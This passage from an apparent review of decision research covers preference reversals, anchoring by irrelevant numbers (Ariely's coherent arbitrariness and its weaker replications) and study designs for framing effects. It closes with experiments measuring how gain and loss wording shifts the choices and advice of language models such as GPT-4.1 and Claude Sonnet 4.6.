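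Circular choices seem to matter much more for delayed payments than for gambles. Li and Loomes, again using repeated questions, asked people about hypothetical payments of £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years. A standard reversal here means choosing the earlier payment but putting a higher value on the later one. They analysed 102 people and found 47 standard reversals and 1 opposite reversal when people stated values. When Li and Loomes inferred the values from choices, there were still 38 standard reversals and 2 opposite ones. Treating differences of £25 or less as ties reduced these to 29 and 1.

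For delayed payments, it is also less clear that the choices are right and the stated values wrong. On average, people's choices implied that they wanted 49% annual interest to wait for the £1,600, while their stated values implied 18%. Li and Loomes point out that the lower rate is closer to the returns in ordinary economic activity. A government that used choices to decide how much to spend on long-term health or environmental projects might give too little weight to the future.

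### Arbitrage and repeated markets

A trader could make money from Anna's reversal. She starts with the $ bet and swaps it for the P bet, which she prefers. The trader buys the P bet from her for $15 and sells her the $ bet for $25. She again owns the $ bet but has $10 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Two groups of economists used arbitrage to make participants lose money on their preference reversals. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that reversals remained about as common but the gaps between prices became smaller. Chu and Chu (1990) found that people stopped reversing after a few losing trades. Kim and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that reversals persist under arbitrage, which fits the first better than the second.

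Markets can also reduce reversals without a trader who exploits anyone. Collins and James note that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced reversals by having people trade in markets instead of pricing bets alone. In one version, people bid in repeated auctions where someone else's bid set the price, so they had no reason to misstate what a bet was worth to them. The usual asymmetry was present at first but had disappeared after five rounds.

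Experience may help people discover what they really prefer, or they may be learning from the market what to say. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that bids in repeated auctions moved towards earlier market prices, even when those prices gave bidders no information about what the goods were worth to them. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that repeated auctions could remove the usual asymmetry and then create the opposite one, in which people chose the $ bet but priced the P bet higher. That would be strange if the auctions were only correcting mistakes. The arbitrage experiments are similarly ambiguous, because a person who has lost money can avoid further losses by changing either her prices or her choices.

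These experiments show that many people will make their answers consistent when inconsistency obviously costs them money. Outside the laboratory, most of them never face a trader who exploits their inconsistency, which may be why it is so common.

### A reversal that has not replicated well

Compatibility between a question and an answer might also affect preferences that don't involve prices. Eldar Shafir (1993) asked people to decide a custody case. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. 64% of people named the parent with strong advantages and disadvantages when asked who should get custody, and 55% named the same parent when asked who should be denied it.

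With only two parents, awarding custody to one means denying it to the other, so under procedure invariance the two percentages should add up to about 100, but they added up to 119. Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject, and this parent offered more of both.

Many Labs 2, a successor to the project that replicated the disease problem, gave the custody case to about 7,900 people. 45.5% awarded custody to the parent with strong advantages and disadvantages, and 47.6% denied it to that parent. The total was 93%, significantly below 100%, whereas Shafir's explanation predicts a total above 100%. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two showed effects like the original, two showed the opposite and four showed none. The average effect was almost exactly zero.

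Cheek and Shafir have defended the original finding. The main question is whether the old scenarios still test the idea. A parent's frequent travel may have seemed a moderate drawback to students around 1990 and a serious one to online participants decades later. If so, the two parents would no longer be evenly matched. This is a reasonable objection to repeating a scenario word for word, but anyone who raises it needs to measure how attractive the features are before running the experiment. Otherwise, any failure could be blamed on the scenario.

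Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for the rival explanation that people distinguish more sharply between options when choosing than when rejecting. An attractive option then wins by a larger margin when people choose, which pushes the total above 100, and an unattractive one loses by a larger margin, which pushes it below 100. This matches the direction of both custody results but doesn't explain why the majority switched sides in each study, since a weaker preference should still favour the same parent.

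The reversal between choosing and pricing has persisted across much larger changes in materials, with P bets and $ bets that used different prizes, probabilities, currencies and payment schemes. It is therefore much better evidence against procedure invariance than the reversal between choosing and rejecting. People do not reliably reverse their preferences in the custody case, so consistent answers from a language model would not show that it is less prone to reversals than people are.

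## Valuations anchored by irrelevant numbers

People who price a $ bet by starting from its prize use an anchor that is part of the bet. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman tested an anchor unrelated to the question. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the result, and then asked for an estimate. People gave higher estimates when the wheel landed on a higher number. The effect of anchors on factual estimates replicates very well. The Many Labs project found larger effects than the original study had.

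A poor guess about the United Nations only reflects a gap in someone's knowledge. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether anchors also change what people will pay for things, which would look more like a change in what they want.

### Social security numbers and keyboards

They began with 55 students in a market research class at MIT's business school. The students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70, but no prices. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, the identification number that the US government issues. They then stated the most they would pay. Some of these decisions led to real purchases, under the same kind of random-offer scheme as in the experiments on bets. The table divides the students into fifths by their two digits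 and gives the average offer in dollars:

| Digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 8.64 | 16.09 | 8.64 | 11.73 | 12.82 | 9.55 |
| Second | 11.82 | 26.82 | 14.45 | 22.45 | 16.18 | 10.64 |
| Third | 13.45 | 29.27 | 12.55 | 18.09 | 15.82 | 12.45 |
| Fourth | 21.18 | 34.55 | 15.45 | 24.55 | 19.27 | 13.27 |
| Highest fifth | 26.18 | 55.64 | 27.91 | 37.55 | 30.00 | 20.64 |

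Students with the highest digits offered two to three and a half times as much as those with the lowest. They offered more for the average wine than any other group offered for the rare one. Yet the order of the products hardly changed from group to group. The keyboard came first in every group, and the rare wine second in four of the five. More than 95% of individual students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

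Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", in which an irrelevant number sets the level of a person's valuations but their relative order is sensible. A sensible order is easy to produce here, because a student who reads that one wine is better than another only has to write a larger number beside the better one.

### The price of an unpleasant noise

Students may not know what a trackball is worth to them until they have used one. The next experiments therefore used a high-pitched noise played through headphones. People could sample the noise in full, and it has no market price.

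In one experiment, 132 participants heard 30 seconds of a noise. Some then answered a hypothetical question about whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, others were asked about 50 cents, and a third group got no question. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to listen to each of nine more sounds, lasting 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question and 44 cents without a question. People also asked for more when the sound was longer, averaging 28, 49 and 66 cents respectively. The gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups didn't close over the nine rounds, even as participants gained plenty of experience with the noise.

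With 90 students, higher payments and sounds of up to ten minutes, the anchor was the first three digits of the social security number, read as an amount such as $6.78. Students with above-median digits asked for $5.76 on average and the rest asked for $3.55. The order of the sounds mattered too:

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
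| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

The two groups' opening prices were fairly close, $3.78 and $5.16, although one sound was six times as long as the other. Each group then adjusted its prices sensibly from that starting point. As a result, students who started with the shortest sound wanted more for five minutes of noise than the other group wanted for ten.

Another 53 students, in groups of six to eight, took part in auctions where they bid the payment they would accept to listen to the sound. The three lowest bidders heard it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Average bids for the three durations were 24, 38 and 67 cents in groups with a 10-cent anchor, and 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11 in groups with a $1 anchor. Bids within each group moved closer together over time, but they remained higher in the $1 groups than in the 10-cent groups.

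### What an observer of the bids would infer

The anchor shifted the whole set of prices but left their order intact, so an economist who saw only the auctions with one anchor could not detect its effect from the bids. With the $1 anchor, bids rose steadily with duration and bidders increasingly agreed with one another, so the economist could reasonably conclude that a minute of noise is worth about $2.11 to these students. An economist who saw only the auctions with the 10-cent anchor would have equally orderly data and conclude that it is worth 67 cents.

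Economists usually test theories of value by checking whether people respond sensibly to changes, such as buying less when a price rises. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that people would pass this test even if they picked at random from what they could afford, since a higher price puts some purchases out of reach. Consistency over time is no better as evidence, because someone who remembers her earlier answers and fits new ones to them will never contradict herself, whatever her first answer was.

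Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's choices don't always reflect their true preferences. In their sequel, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they argue that if people don't reliably know what they like, voluntary trade may not make them better off.

### Precedents and their limits

Ariely and his colleagues think that a shopper starts with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. An offer of $25 is inside both ranges, so she could reasonably accept or refuse it for either wine. If she agrees to pay $25 for the average wine, for whatever reason, that decision becomes a precedent, and she has to value the rare wine at more than $25.

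To test this, they gave 44 students three different noises, each with its own anchor. Half of the students got the anchors in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the rest got them in reverse. Even for the third noise, the first anchor had more influence than the last. Students whose anchors had risen to 90 cents asked for 45 cents, while those whose anchors had fallen to 10 cents asked for 63. If the students had treated each anchor as information about the noise it came with, the latest one should have mattered most.

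Precedents explain why prices stay in order, but not why they move towards the anchor. A student who refuses to pay $85 for a keyboard has ruled out only prices of $85 and above, so she could still offer $16. Ariely and his colleagues deliberately take no position on what causes the movement towards the anchor.

The anchor's influence also seems to have been narrow. Students who had priced the ten-minute noises ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Their digits affected their prices but not their rankings. The students with three anchors chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. The anchors had no significant effect on that choice either, though an effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 44.

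Anchors also affect trade-offs that don't involve money. In a final experiment, 59 people at Berkeley chose between enduring the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would endure up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. People would endure longer noises to avoid larger drinks, so these answers were also coherent.

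### Replications with smaller effects

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory at UCLA. They replaced the social security digits with a random number that each student generated on a computer. In the first of three experiments with products, 79 students stated selling prices. The correlation between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across six goods, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. Only a financial calculator showed a large effect, with an average price of $10 for the lowest fifth of anchors and $32 for the highest. When other students stated buying prices, the calculator's average price fell from $15 for the lowest fifth to $10 for the highest, so the first result was probably due to chance. They found no anchoring in a fourth experiment, with 108 students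 and six simple lotteries.

A replication of the noise experiment has been more disputed. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Prices averaged 19.6 cents after the 10-cent question and 25.2 cents after the 50-cent one. This 29% difference was not statistically significant and was about half the 50% difference in the original experiment.

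Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied that the result was not a failure to replicate. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a percentage effect much larger than the original. They also pointed out that duration had less effect in Bologna than at MIT, and that the anchor's effect relative to that of duration was about the same in both. This is a fair defence of the original finding, but the replication is too imprecise to offer it much support. The comparison can't be improved much, because Maniadis and colleagues report that the data from the original experiment are lost.

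*On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2019) reports the most precise test. In Amsterdam, 316 participants each rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then stated their lowest selling price. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 and those with low rolls for €5.79. Each extra euro in the anchor added about 2 cents to the lowest selling price, with a margin of error of 12 cents either way. In the original experiment, each extra dollar had added roughly 24 cents to the valuation of the average wine.

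The table compares people with higher and lower anchors across these studies:

| Study | People | Product | Source of the anchor | Extra price with a high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Six goods | Social security digits | 76% |
| Ariely and colleagues | 132 | Noise | Experimenter's offer | 50% |
| Ariely and colleagues | 90 | Noise | Social security digits | 62% |
| Ariely and colleagues | 53 | Noise, in auctions | Experimenter's offer | 202% |
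| Ariely and colleagues | 44 | Noise | Experimenter's offer | 117% |
| Maniadis and colleagues | 116 | Noise | Experimenter's offer | 29% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Six goods (buying) | Computer | −1% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 108 | Lotteries | Computer | −4% |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | Wine | Die | 5% |

Fudenberg and colleagues describe two studies whose results fall in between. Simonson and Drolet used social security digits and found a moderate effect on buying prices but none on selling prices. Bergman and colleagues used the same design as the original study and found smaller effects. Simonsohn repeats the product experiment in his class every year and counts it among the successful replications.

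### Why some anchors work and others don't

The published version of the Amsterdam study, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), includes a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which people's answers had real consequences. Anchors had a sizeable effect when people could have taken them as informative, and none when the number was plainly random. An experimenter who asks "would you do it for 50 cents?" may seem to be hinting at a reasonable payment. In an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, a third of participants thought that even their social security digits were informative.

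On this explanation, anchoring is partly a case of information leakage, and a participant who follows a hint about the price is no more confused than a patient who worries about "20% mortality". But the evidence is thin, because all of the results with plainly random anchors came from two papers, the Amsterdam study and the one by Fudenberg and colleagues, which may differ from the rest in other ways. The hint explanation also doesn't easily explain why students who were given three anchors stayed closest to the first.

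A much larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, supports the same distinction. Across 2,601 results of all kinds, including factual estimates, it found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when participants had a financial incentive. Experiments on prices often have both a random anchor and a financial incentive.

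Familiarity probably also matters, since people who often buy something have prices to remember. Ioannidis and colleagues found stronger anchoring for unfamiliar products, at least among the studies with possibly informative anchors. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) found that anchors shifted wage demands more among people with less education and less experience of paid work. But this explanation is too flexible, because researchers can disagree about what counts as familiar. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that anchoring vanished for lotteries because people are familiar with them, while the meta-analysis classifies the same lotteries as unfamiliar.

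Researchers also cannot yet identify which people are easily swayed by anchors, because measures of susceptibility are unreliable. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion from more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*.

### A stable ranking without an exact price

The evidence for coherent arbitrariness has held up better for the claim that people price different amounts consistently than for the claim that irrelevant numbers shift those prices. Even in Bologna, where the anchor had no clear effect, students asked for 84% more for a minute of noise than for ten seconds. The Amsterdam result suggests that not just any number will change people's prices for something as ordinary as wine.

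After stating their prices, the participants in Amsterdam traded the wine with one another and then priced it again. The average distance between a person's price and the mean initial price in their trading group fell from €2.06 to €1.64. They may have been conforming, or reasonably using other people's bids as clues to the wine's shop price.

The evidence best fits the view that people often have a range of acceptable prices and a much firmer ranking of the goods themselves. A shopper can prefer the rare wine to the average one, be willing to pay $1 but not $500 for either, and still have no settled preference between the average wine and $20. Her preferences are real but incomplete, like the phone customer's. An anchor can move her price within the range without contradicting her preferences, but it would contradict them if it made her value the average wine above the rare one.

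The width of these ranges is much less certain. The $16 and $56 figures for the keyboard are averages for different groups of students. Each student had only one social security number and priced the keyboard once, so the experiment couldn't show that the same student would have offered $16 with one number and $56 with another. If a student would accept any price in that range, her attitude wouldn't settle most real shopping decisions.

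## Seeing one wording or both: study designs and the single prompt

The keyboard experiment and the original disease experiment could only compare groups. To show that one person answers inconsistently, researchers need a within-subject design, in which each participant answers every version of the question.

### What a gap between groups says about individuals

Between-subject results put limits on how many people the wording affects. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave the disease problem to Princeton students. Of those who read the gain wording first, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who read the loss wording first. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 32% of the students would have chosen differently had they started with the other wording. The share could be as high as 82%, if 57% would gamble only under the loss wording and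 another 25% only under the gain wording. The same averages would also arise if every student chose partly at random and the loss wording raised each student's chance of gambling by 32 points.

Study design matters in moral philosophy, where some people cite framing effects as evidence that moral judgments are unreliable. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. The average effect in between-subject designs was $d = 0.50$, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subject designs can't accurately measure how far framing affects moral judgments. They therefore tested four types of moral framing within subjects, and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some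 moral judgments are unreliable.

### People who answer both versions

LeBoeuf and Shafir's 292 students went on to answer the other version of the disease problem about 50 minutes later, after a series of unrelated tasks. The programmes had new names, so that a repeated "Program A" wouldn't give the connection away. The students also answered two versions of an election problem, in which the candidates' policies stayed the same but a different candidate represented the status quo. The table gives the results, with the last three columns calculated from the published percentages:

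| Problem | Gap in first answers | Same choice both times | Usual switch | Opposite switch | Gap over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 32 points | 72% | 21% | 7% | 14 points |
| Election | 16 points | 62% | 22% | 16% | 5 points |

Some of these switches are probably the wavering that people also show in repeated choices between bets, which should go in either direction about equally often. But in the disease problem, three times as many students switched in the usual direction as in the opposite one, which is good evidence that the wording affected them. In the election problem, the difference between 22% and 16% could easily be due to chance.

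The 14-point gap is the average of the gaps in the first and second answers. The gap in the first answers was 32 points, so the gap in the second answers must have been about −4. If every student had repeated their first choice, the second gap would have been −32, because the students who read the loss wording second had read the gain wording first. It would have been about +32 if the first answer had not influenced the second. The actual gap was close to halfway between these two values.

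In a meta-analysis of framing studies published between 1997 and 2003, the effect shrank even more for choices between a certain option and a gamble, from an average $d$ of 0.50 in between-subject designs to 0.18 in within-subject designs. But the 15 within-subject estimates varied a lot and came from different experiments than the between-subject ones, so the design may not explain the whole difference. For labels such as "75% lean", the average was larger in within-subject designs (0.51 compared with 0.24), but only two estimates were within-subject.

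Researchers usually separate the two versions with a delay or other questions because they expect participants to notice the connection and repeat their first answer. *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) reports three experiments that tested these precautions. Framing effects appeared even without them, and adding them brought no convincing benefit. People may be worse at spotting the purpose of a study than researchers assume. In a 2009 study, psychology students who saw within-subject versions of several classic experiments mostly could not guess the hypothesis.

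Aczel and colleagues take their results as a reason to doubt that these tests measure coherence. People who read both versions in quick succession and still answer differently may not regard the two as the same problem. But they may also just answer each question without comparing it with the last one. An experimenter has to ask participants which is the case.

### Whether people think their answers should match

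In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 students nine pairs of problems on a computer, never showing the two problems in a pair consecutively. The wording changed the average answer in eight of the nine pairs. She then showed the students each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same or differently.

In the disease problem, 65% of the students gave different answers to the two versions, but only 10% thought the versions should be treated differently. At least 55% must therefore have broken a rule they accepted. Frisch calls this a "true framing effect". The 65% is much higher than the 28% who switched at Princeton, partly because her students answered on a ten-point scale, where moving from 3 to 4 counts as a different answer.

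Other pairs gave the opposite result. On average, the students estimated that they would play tennis with a painful elbow about ten times in six months if they had paid $300 to join a club, and about six times if they hadn't. Most said the payment should make a difference. Economists disagree, since the money is gone either way, but these students were following a principle they held, so Frisch calls this a "pseudo framing effect". The same goes for economist Richard Thaler's problem about buying a beer to drink on the beach. Students offered more if the beer came from a fancy hotel than from a run-down grocery store, and 60% thought the source should matter.

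Frisch's sample was very small, and asking whether two problems "should be treated the same" may suggest that they should. But 60% or more of the students rejected that suggestion for the beer and tennis club problems, so they weren't simply agreeing with the experimenter. Her results suggest that people usually miss the equivalence in the disease problem rather than disregard it, because her students gave conflicting answers before they saw the two versions together. She doesn't report which answer they would have given up.

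### Who avoids contradicting themselves

LeBoeuf and Shafir also measured their students' "need for cognition", a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys thinking hard. In the disease problem, 79% of students with above-median scores chose the same programme both times, compared with 65% of those with below-median scores. But the wording affected the first answers of both groups equally. The students with higher scores were more likely to stick to their first choice, which the wording had already influenced. Similarly, people who have priced one unpleasant noise fit their later prices to the first.

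Another of their experiments tested whether extra thought helps people who see only one version. They gave 365 students up to seven framing problems and asked half of them to justify their choices. Framing affected the answers to every problem, and neither a higher need for cognition nor having to justify choices reliably reduced the effect. In the choice between surgery and radiation, the framing effect was significant only among students who had to justify their choices.

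The evidence on intelligence follows the same pattern. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found in 1998 that more able students were less prone to framing effects, but LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that those students had answered both versions. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven later studies in which framing effects and many other biases were unrelated to ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from their research group, specifies that this holds for between-subject designs.

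However, between-subject designs are poor at identifying which people are susceptible to framing. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* used the failing $600 investment to test whether several measures of thinking style could predict who makes "frame-consistent" choices, meaning the certain option under the gain wording or the gamble under the loss wording. None did, either among 190 students or among 316 online workers. But someone who always prefers certainty counts as frame-consistent if she gets the gain wording and as frame-inconsistent if she gets the loss wording, even though the wording has no effect on her. This much error could easily hide a real relationship between thinking style and susceptibility.

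Consistency also seems to depend on noticing or remembering that the two versions are connected. When Irwin Levin and colleagues presented the versions a week apart in a 2002 study, need for cognition no longer predicted who was consistent.

Expertise may not help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that framing effects on moral judgments were no smaller among philosophers, even those highly expert in the issues. The same was true of order effects, in which people judge a pair of moral dilemmas differently depending on which they read first. People who read both cases can therefore still be influenced by how the cases are presented.

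### Which design tests rationality?

Kahneman argued that ordinary life is more like a between-subject experiment. A patient usually hears either a survival rate or a mortality rate, and a shopper sees one label on the mince. Neither can compare two versions, so what they would do if they saw both is often irrelevant.

Comparing ratings from different groups can mislead. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, described in the textbook *Research Methods in Psychology*, one group rated how large the number 9 is and another rated 221. The average rating was higher for 9 (5.13) than for 221 (3.10). Birnbaum's explanation was that people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

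This is a serious problem for framing experiments that rely on ratings. If one group rates "80% lean" beef higher than another group rates "20% fat" beef, the two groups may have the same opinion of the beef but have compared it with different things. The objection is weaker for the disease problem, because participants choose between two programmes on the same page. Choosing the certain programme means that 200 people live, whatever participants compare the programmes with.

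A different objection is that coherence is a relation between a person's answers, so it can be tested only when one person gives both. A student who chose to save 200 people for certain hasn't yet answered the version about letting 400 die. An experimenter does need both answers to observe a conflict, but the person need not see both versions together for there to be one. Suppose a surgeon reads survival rates at one hospital and mortality rates at another, and operates on patients at the first whom she would send for radiation at the second. Her decisions conflict even if she never compares them. Showing her both files would instead test whether she accepts that the cases are alike and what she does about it.

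The most informative way to find out whether someone has a preference is to combine the designs. The experimenter presents the two versions far enough apart that one answer doesn't influence the other, then shows the person both versions and her answers. If she picks one answer and keeps to it later, she has at least formed a preference. If she is content to leave both answers as they are, it is hard to say which option she prefers. People often find it difficult to reconcile their answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir compare the two frames to an ambiguous drawing of a cube, which people see first one way and then the other, even when they know both are possible.

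### Two wordings, one model

Giving a language model two wordings in separate conversations resembles a between-subject study, except that all the answers come from copies of the same system. An experimenter can't find out what a Princeton student who started with the gain wording would have chosen if she had started with the loss wording, but can return a model to the same starting point and try the other wording, as long as the developer hasn't updated the model.

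This makes a gap between wordings more informative for a model than for a group of people, where the gap doesn't show how many participants were affected. If a model chooses the gamble in 25% of runs under one wording and 57% under the other, with enough runs to rule out chance, the wording has changed that one system's probability of gambling by about 32 percentage points.

Putting both wordings in one conversation resembles a within-subject study in which the Princeton students could still see their first answers while completing the second questionnaire. If the model's answers match, it may have recognised that the wordings are equivalent, or it may have just copied its earlier answer.

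An experimenter can separate these explanations by editing the conversation to contain the opposite first answer, then asking the second version. If the model goes along with whichever answer the experimenter has planted, its consistency is weak evidence of a preference between the options. The evidence is better if the model objects to the planted answer, or chooses against it and explains why. People sometimes fail this kind of test too. In "choice blindness" experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, many people didn't notice when the experimenters secretly swapped the photograph they had chosen for another, and went on to explain why they had preferred the new one.

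Researchers can also ask a model Frisch's question. After it has answered the two versions in separate conversations, they can show it both in a new conversation and ask whether the answers should match. If it replies that they should, even though its own answers differed, it has responded as most of her students did to the disease problem. But a correct reply is weak evidence by itself, because the disease problem is famous and the model may have learned the textbook answer. New problems with unfamiliar stories and numbers would be a better test.

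An experimenter can also give a model both descriptions in a single prompt and ask for one decision. This rules out contradictory answers, but the decision may still depend on which description comes first. The experimenter can check this by swapping them.

The distinction between the two designs is less clear for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Such a model may read that 200 of 600 people will be saved and write in its working that 400 will die. Its context window then contains both descriptions, although the user supplied only one. A person who does the subtraction before choosing is in much the same position.

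### One forgetful person or a crowd

Researchers often run the same prompt hundreds of times and report the results as if each run were a participant. The runs could be like one person answering repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers, or like a sample of different people.

On the first reading, variation between runs is like the inconsistency of a person who doesn't always pick the same bet. A model that chooses the certain programme in 90% of runs under both wordings leans steadily towards it, even though individual runs differ. If it chooses that programme in 90% of runs under one wording and 10% under the other, it has no settled preference between the programmes, and the difference can't be due to different participants because every run tests the same model. On this reading, a thousand runs measure one model's tendencies precisely but reveal little about other models, just as testing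 one student a thousand times would reveal little about other students.

On the second reading, models learn from text by a great many people, so perhaps each run imitates a different kind of person. If a model gives one of two answers in 70% of runs, that would reflect a population in which 70% of people would give that answer. Two runs that disagree would then be no more contradictory than two people who disagree. A gap between wordings might show only that the model has learned how people respond to framing. This reading would remove much of the evidence against attributing attitudes to the model, but only by making its answers poor evidence of any attitudes of its own.

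If the runs were like different people, they should differ in stable ways. People who put a high value on one $ bet also tend to put a high value on another, so a model that takes one gamble in a conversation should tend to take others in the same conversation. This would need careful testing, since the model might gamble again only because its earlier gamble is in the context window. The overall split should also look like that of a human population. Under gain wording, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every run, whereas 28% of students in the original disease experiment chose the gamble.

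The forgetful person is therefore the better comparison for a model that receives the same plain prompt each time. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are the same in every run, and only the random draw of tokens differs. The crowd becomes a better comparison when the experimenter describes a different person in each prompt and asks the model to answer as that person would. A framing effect in those answers would be evidence about the characters the model portrays. The same model might show a larger effect, or none, when not playing a part.

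## Gain and loss wording in language models

The first framing experiments on language models used systems that are now out of date. According to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, a model from 2020, showed a framing effect on classic problems. In 2024 Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues found framing effects and other biases in models' decisions. Recent experiments use newer models and usually present the gain and loss wordings in separate conversations.

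### Four versions of the disease problem

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* tested six models, all of which answered without intermediate steps. The four scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment in a storm and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain wording, such as "200 people are saved for certain", and a matching loss wording, such as "400 people will die for certain". The experimenters ran every prompt 30 times and shuffled the order of the options.

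In some runs, the model could first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, which gave details of both options such as cost, timing and worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the gap in percentage points between the two wordings with and without them:

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
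|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, the wording affected all six models in the same direction as it affects people. Five of the six gaps were at least 41 points, compared with the 20 to 30 points that large studies of people usually find.

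The size of the gap also depended on the exact sentences. The experimenters wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Across these three versions, the gap without cards varied by 7 points for the steadiest model and by 50 for the least steady. Sampling error could explain a few points of variation, but not 50. An experiment that uses only one version of the disease problem can therefore give a very misleading estimate of a model's gap.

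### Does more information help?

Allowing two cards reduced the gap in every model, but this doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, such as delays and unknown side effects. Models that read cards already chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so more reasons to choose it could only raise the rate under loss wording and shrink the gap. The cards also mentioned both what each option would save and what it would lose. Finally, the format changed. A model without cards answered at once, while a model with cards first had to select which ones to read.

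GPT-4o-mini's results are hard to explain in any of these ways. Its gap grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four, even though it read more reasons to avoid the gamble. Before most of the runs, the experimenters set 10 points as the largest gap that would matter little in practice. Only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit had a gap reliably below that.

The study also includes 198 students at Penn State, whose answers make a poor benchmark. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, students chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. But they always saw the outbreak and the fund described as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire described as losses, so the topic or tiredness by the end of the survey could have caused the difference. They also decided how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have differed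 from the rest in other ways.

### Yes, no and uncertain

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two gambles. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used 240 more realistic decisions, such as whether to adopt a treatment. They covered health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. One prompt might give a 60% chance of a favourable outcome, and its counterpart a 40% chance of not achieving it. The model had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

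Switching from gain to loss wording changed the recommendation in 32% of 6,644 comparisons, but only 42 changed from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. In the other 98% of changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 cases), followed by "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases). These two shifts made up 92% of all changes, so loss wording mostly made the advice more negative.

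Loss wording makes people and models more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but it made models less willing to recommend a risky action in the advice prompts. The two results are compatible because the advice prompts described the outcome of only one option. These prompts are closer to the choice between surgery and radiation, where mortality figures made surgery less attractive, than to a choice between a certain loss and a gamble.

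GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of cases, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL in 22% or 23%. The experimenters also repeated some prompts with three of the models, using more conversational wording. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time, while runs with different wordings disagreed 34% of the time.

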